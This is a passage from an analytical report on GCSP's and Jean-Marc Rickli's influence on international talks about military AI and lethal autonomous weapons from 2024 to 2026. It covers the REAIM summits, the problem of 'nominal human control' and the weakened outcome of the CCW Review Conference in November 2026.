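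The best evidence that REAIM itself influenced governments comes from UNIDIR's five regional consultations in 2025. States reported that since 2024 they had written, reviewed or begun to apply national AI strategies and defence frameworks, and had identified good practice in buying weapons and reviewing their legality. Afina credits the "catalytic effect of sustained regional dialogue". However, these were self-reports, UNIDIR had run the consultations, and South Korea and Spain had paid for the report. Some of the strategies might have appeared anyway. The report's executive summary and background do not link any of these changes to GCSP or Rickli.

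The public evidence of GCSP's influence on military AI consists mostly of activity. Rickli's team gave more than 50 presentations and about as many interviews in 2025, and GCSP counts over 1,900 downloads of an article from his working group. In its annual report, GCSP says that policymakers working on Ukraine use its guide to possible ceasefire terms, but it makes no comparable claim for Rickli's work on military AI. The evidence for the Global Commission is more concrete. States cited its report in Pathways to Action, as HCSS (2026), the Hague think tank that runs the commission's secretariat, notes.

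The largest changes of position in these years were losses of support for the summit texts. China endorsed the first text but neither of the later ones, and the United States stopped endorsing them at the third summit. Expert meetings probably had little influence on either decision. They may matter more to smaller governments that are still writing their first policies, but showing this would require a national document or statement that draws on a particular workshop, and none is known for Rickli's workshops.

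The discussion is also moving closer to Geneva, where GCSP is based. Many states told UNIDIR that they preferred to negotiate within the UN, and in 2025 the General Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva, planned for June 2026. UNIDIR's director described REAIM as "at an inflection point" (UNIDIR, 2026), and RSIS noted that the third summit ended without mention of a fourth.

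## Binding rules, norms and human control, 2024 to 2026

The GGE's new mandate in 2024 was to outline an instrument, but it left open whether that instrument would be binding. GCSP advised states on this work twice that year, in a statement to the group on 5 March and in a longer document, *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), published on 24 May. Both set out GCSP's position, which is not necessarily Rickli's.

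GCSP (2024) names only Simon Cleobury as expert for the March statement. GCSP told the chair that this was its "first time taking the floor", but delegates often use that phrase for their first remarks at a particular session, so it is unclear whether GCSP had addressed the GGE before. GCSP does list Rickli as one of four contributors to the submission, with Cleobury, Federico Mantellassi and Nicolò Borgesano, but does not show who wrote which part. A paper Rickli wrote with Mantellassi and the interviews he gave in 2024 and 2025 are better sources for his own views.

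### What Rickli wrote about Ukraine

In March 2024, GCSP told the GGE that Ukraine and Gaza were evidence of "an already highly autonomous battlefield". A month later, Rickli and Mantellassi (2024) were more cautious in *The War in Ukraine*, describing the appearances of AI in that war as "sporadic". They wrote that soldiers reportedly still uploaded data by hand, and that Ukraine had needed tanks, trained personnel and mine-clearing equipment, "not more AI", for its second counter-offensive.

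Rickli and Mantellassi nevertheless thought that both armies were edging closer to fully autonomous weapons. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object, and Ukrainian forces reportedly let it do so without an operator when jamming cut the radio link. A new version of Russia's Lancet munition can reportedly fly in swarms and find its own targets. But swarming in the strict sense, where drones respond to one another's behaviour, remained "elusive for now".

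The reports about Saker Scout are hard to reconcile with what Rickli later told Sievers (2025) in *Keynote speech by Jean-Marc Rickli on artificial intelligence*, that "we have not yet seen a fully autonomous lethal autonomous weapon system". He may have been using a stricter definition. In the same interview, he described a fully autonomous weapon as one that understands its context and defines, identifies and strikes its target. A drone that searches for types of object that people have chosen would not meet that standard, but it would fit the broader description of LAWS common in the Geneva talks.

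### How human control becomes nominal

GCSP's central argument in 2024 was that a promise of human control means little unless states specify what the human must be able to do. The argument starts with why armed forces want autonomy, which is largely to decide faster than their opponents. That gives them a reason to shorten the time an operator has to question a target. According to Rickli and Mantellassi, GIS Arta, an application used in Ukraine that passes each target to the most suitable weapon nearby, had already cut the delay before artillery fired by a factor of almost ten.

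Complex AI makes the operator's task harder still. In *New wars, new weapons, and lots of ethical questions*, Foulkes quotes Rickli as saying that with machine learning "you're not programming the final outcome" but a process, which itself changes. Specialists then struggle to trace a result to its causes. Commanders can sometimes keep control, since they can use an opaque system sensibly if tests have shown how it behaves in similar conditions. The danger is greatest when combat conditions differ from those in the tests.

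Operators who cannot check a recommendation may accept it anyway. In the submission, GCSP cited research that people trust machines too much, especially under stress, a heavy workload or time pressure. The claim is plausible, but the works GCSP cited, an article by James Johnson and a blog post by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, are not experiments with weapon operators, so they cannot show how often an operator would approve a bad target.

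GCSP called the likely result "nominal human control", meaning human approval that is formally given but is not an effective check on the weapon. It warned the GGE that such oversight could make weapons look lawful under IHL without making them safer. GCSP did not mention a further risk. If LAWS are weapons that act without further human intervention, and a hurried approval counts as intervention, a government could argue that its weapon is not a LAWS and that new rules on LAWS do not apply to it.

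In its March statement, GCSP therefore proposed a test for human control that applies whether states call it "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The person exercising control must have the contextual understanding and the cognitive and physical capacity to "critically engage with any system's suggestions or actions".

A hypothetical operator receives sixty proposed targets an hour from an AI system and has one minute to approve or reject each. Every target appears as a point on a map with a confidence score. She has the physical capacity to intervene, because the reject button works. But she lacks contextual understanding, because she cannot see the evidence behind the score or find out whether civilians have entered the building. After several hours at this pace, her cognitive capacity is doubtful too. Her control is nominal, even though she has approved every strike. For her control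 to pass the test, her commanders might have to show her the original images, let her hold a target for further checks and accept fewer strikes an hour.

The test is not yet precise enough to serve as a legal standard. GCSP did not define how much understanding is "necessary", so two states could set very different thresholds. It asked states to consider how to verify compliance, but this would be difficult because an inspector who learned that an operator had approved every target could not tell from that alone whether the operator had deferred to the system or the system had been accurate.

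Jamming creates a different problem, because an operator who has lost the link to a drone cannot physically stop it. Rickli told Sievers about two remedies used in Ukraine: fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot connected, and algorithms that take over navigation when the connection fails. A rule that required a working link until the moment of attack would favour the cables. GCSP wanted states to spell out design restrictions of this kind.

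In its submission, GCSP also told the GGE that current wars provided "clear evidence" that AI-enabled targeting does not lead to fewer civilian casualties. It referred to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. According to reports summarised by Foulkes, Lavender selected up to 37,000 targets, and the people who made the final decision had only seconds for each. The system also reportedly factored in an acceptable number of civilian deaths, often 15 or 20.

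If accurate, these reports are strong evidence that human approval can become a formality, but weaker evidence about how AI affects civilian deaths. Commanders presumably set the acceptable number of deaths, and a careful operator applying the same limit might have approved many of the same strikes. Because Lavender proposes targets for people to approve, it does not fit the usual description of a LAWS, and rules limited to LAWS might not cover it.

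### GCSP's route to binding rules

In the submission, GCSP supported the two-tier approach. It thought the GGE offered the most realistic chance of making at least the first tier, the prohibition, binding. It wanted the group to use its current mandate to agree on recommendations for a legally binding instrument.

This is much clearer support for binding rules than Rickli gave in 2018, when he and Davis doubted that states would ever ban the development of LAWS. But the two positions are compatible, because the prohibition GCSP wanted covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Rickli's own preference is unclear from the interviews. He told Sievers that UN negotiations to ban fully autonomous weapons had not yet succeeded, but did not say whether he preferred a treaty or norms.

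States can accept the first tier fairly easily because it is already unlawful to use a weapon that cannot be used in line with IHL. A treaty would add more to existing law if it named the features that make a weapon unacceptable. GCSP asked states to identify such features but did not propose a list.

GCSP wanted norms to develop alongside the GGE's work. It suggested that governments that had already signed political declarations on human control meet regularly and develop codes of conduct from those declarations. The UN's regional disarmament centres could help. GCSP also suggested an annual session on military AI in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

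If the GGE could not agree on a binding instrument, GCSP expected a large majority of states to support negotiations in the General Assembly, where one state's objection cannot stop a vote. It presented this as a forecast rather than a direct recommendation. It advised against a parallel process while the GGE was still working, arguing that such a process was unlikely to produce a prohibition ratified by all the major states.

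### Other positions on new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also favoured two tiers and a new CCW protocol, but with more specific prohibitions. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, which it published in June 2026, called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wanted limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. The ban on weapons that target people would probably go beyond existing law, because a weapon that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers might otherwise be lawful.

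China's version of the two-tier approach would prohibit far less. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako explains that China would ban only systems that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve beyond control. A drone with a working off switch would escape this ban, however badly it distinguished soldiers from civilians. GCSP was right that the GGE agreed on two tiers only in a very general sense, since states differed widely on which weapons to prohibit.

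Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. The argument has some force, because IHL already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. These duties fall on states and individuals, not on machines. Supporters of new rules reply that this leaves an accountability gap when a machine selects the target. Existing law also relies largely on states to review their own weapons, and Mako notes that the major powers disclose little about what they are building.

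The problem of nominal human control is another reason not to rely on existing law alone. A general duty to take precautions does not specify how long an officer should examine a target or what evidence to demand. But a treaty that referred only vaguely to human control would leave the same questions open, while a detailed code of conduct could answer them. GCSP's reasoning therefore supports precise rules more strongly than binding ones.

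Many campaigners care more about getting a new treaty on autonomous weapons than about where states negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, is campaigning for one. States had also begun to develop an alternative to the CCW. According to CIVICUS's *SWITZERLAND*, UN member states met in New York in May 2025 for the first time to discuss how to regulate these weapons.

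### The end of the GGE's mandate

By early 2026 the GGE was working from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson reports that in January the chair moved this phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. This move made human control look more like an additional duty, which Russia and the United States opposed.

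Some observers thought the draft was too weak. They objected that it only recommended legal reviews, testing and training, and that it still allowed states to acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Some also wanted it to restore agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

The draft that states considered in September was closer to what GCSP had asked for in 2024. Human Rights Watch (2026) singled out paragraph 36, which listed components of human control and judgement, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human could assess whether an attack complied with the law. It urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. The group instead adopted a report that Løvold (2026) calls "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The mandate ended with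 that session.

In November 2025, 156 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling on the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to complete its elements for an instrument. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their joint call for a binding instrument (La Télé, *Robots tueurs : le CICR et Guterres relancent l'appel à les interdire*, 2026).

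### The Review Conference of November 2026

The decision then passed to the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties could open negotiations on a new protocol. Guterres urged them to do so on the opening day, 16 November, according to Blick's *L'ONU appelle à agir contre les robots tueurs* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

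Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened in closed talks. On Friday the draft was for a "framework protocol". Supporters of a treaty then dropped the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

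A Swiss news agency report in Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), presents the same decision more favourably, as an agreement among 128 states to develop an international framework over two years, but notes that a binding agreement is out of reach for now. The talks continue, and a later CCW meeting could still adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, though any party can block that step. The mandate also no longer mentions prohibitions and restrictions, the two parts of the approach GCSP had recommended.

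GCSP's preferred route has so far produced no binding prohibition. The submission cited a call by Guterres and the ICRC's president for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. When in den Bosch spoke to Le Poidevin in March, he already expected states to miss that deadline.

GCSP's forecast about the General Assembly is harder to judge, because GCSP did not say when the GGE's efforts would count as a failure. Supporters of the CCW can now argue that the process is still under way and a parallel one would be premature. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must go elsewhere. In den Bosch had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the parties could not agree.

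The votes so far do not guarantee a large majority for opening negotiations in the Assembly. The 2025 resolution supported the completion of the GGE's work, which is a smaller commitment. The 98 states counted in November are just over half of the UN's 193 members, although others that did not speak in Geneva might join them.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably begin without Russia and the United States. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, and the ICRC cites both as evidence that treaties can work. But several European states have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of threats from Russia, which never joined it. GCSP advised patience in 2024 because it wanted a prohibition that all the major states would ratify. That reason is weaker now, since those states have taken part in the CCW talks for years without accepting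 one.

GCSP's proposal for codes of conduct does not depend on consensus in the CCW. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that a "ban or bust" view of the talks can hide points states already agree on. Governments that have signed declarations on human control could, for example, use a code to set how much time and information an operator needs before approving a target. The code would not be legally binding, and the loss of American and Chinese support for the REAIM texts suggests that the largest military powers might stay out. But it would give treaty negotiators a definition of human control that some armed forces had already tried to apply.
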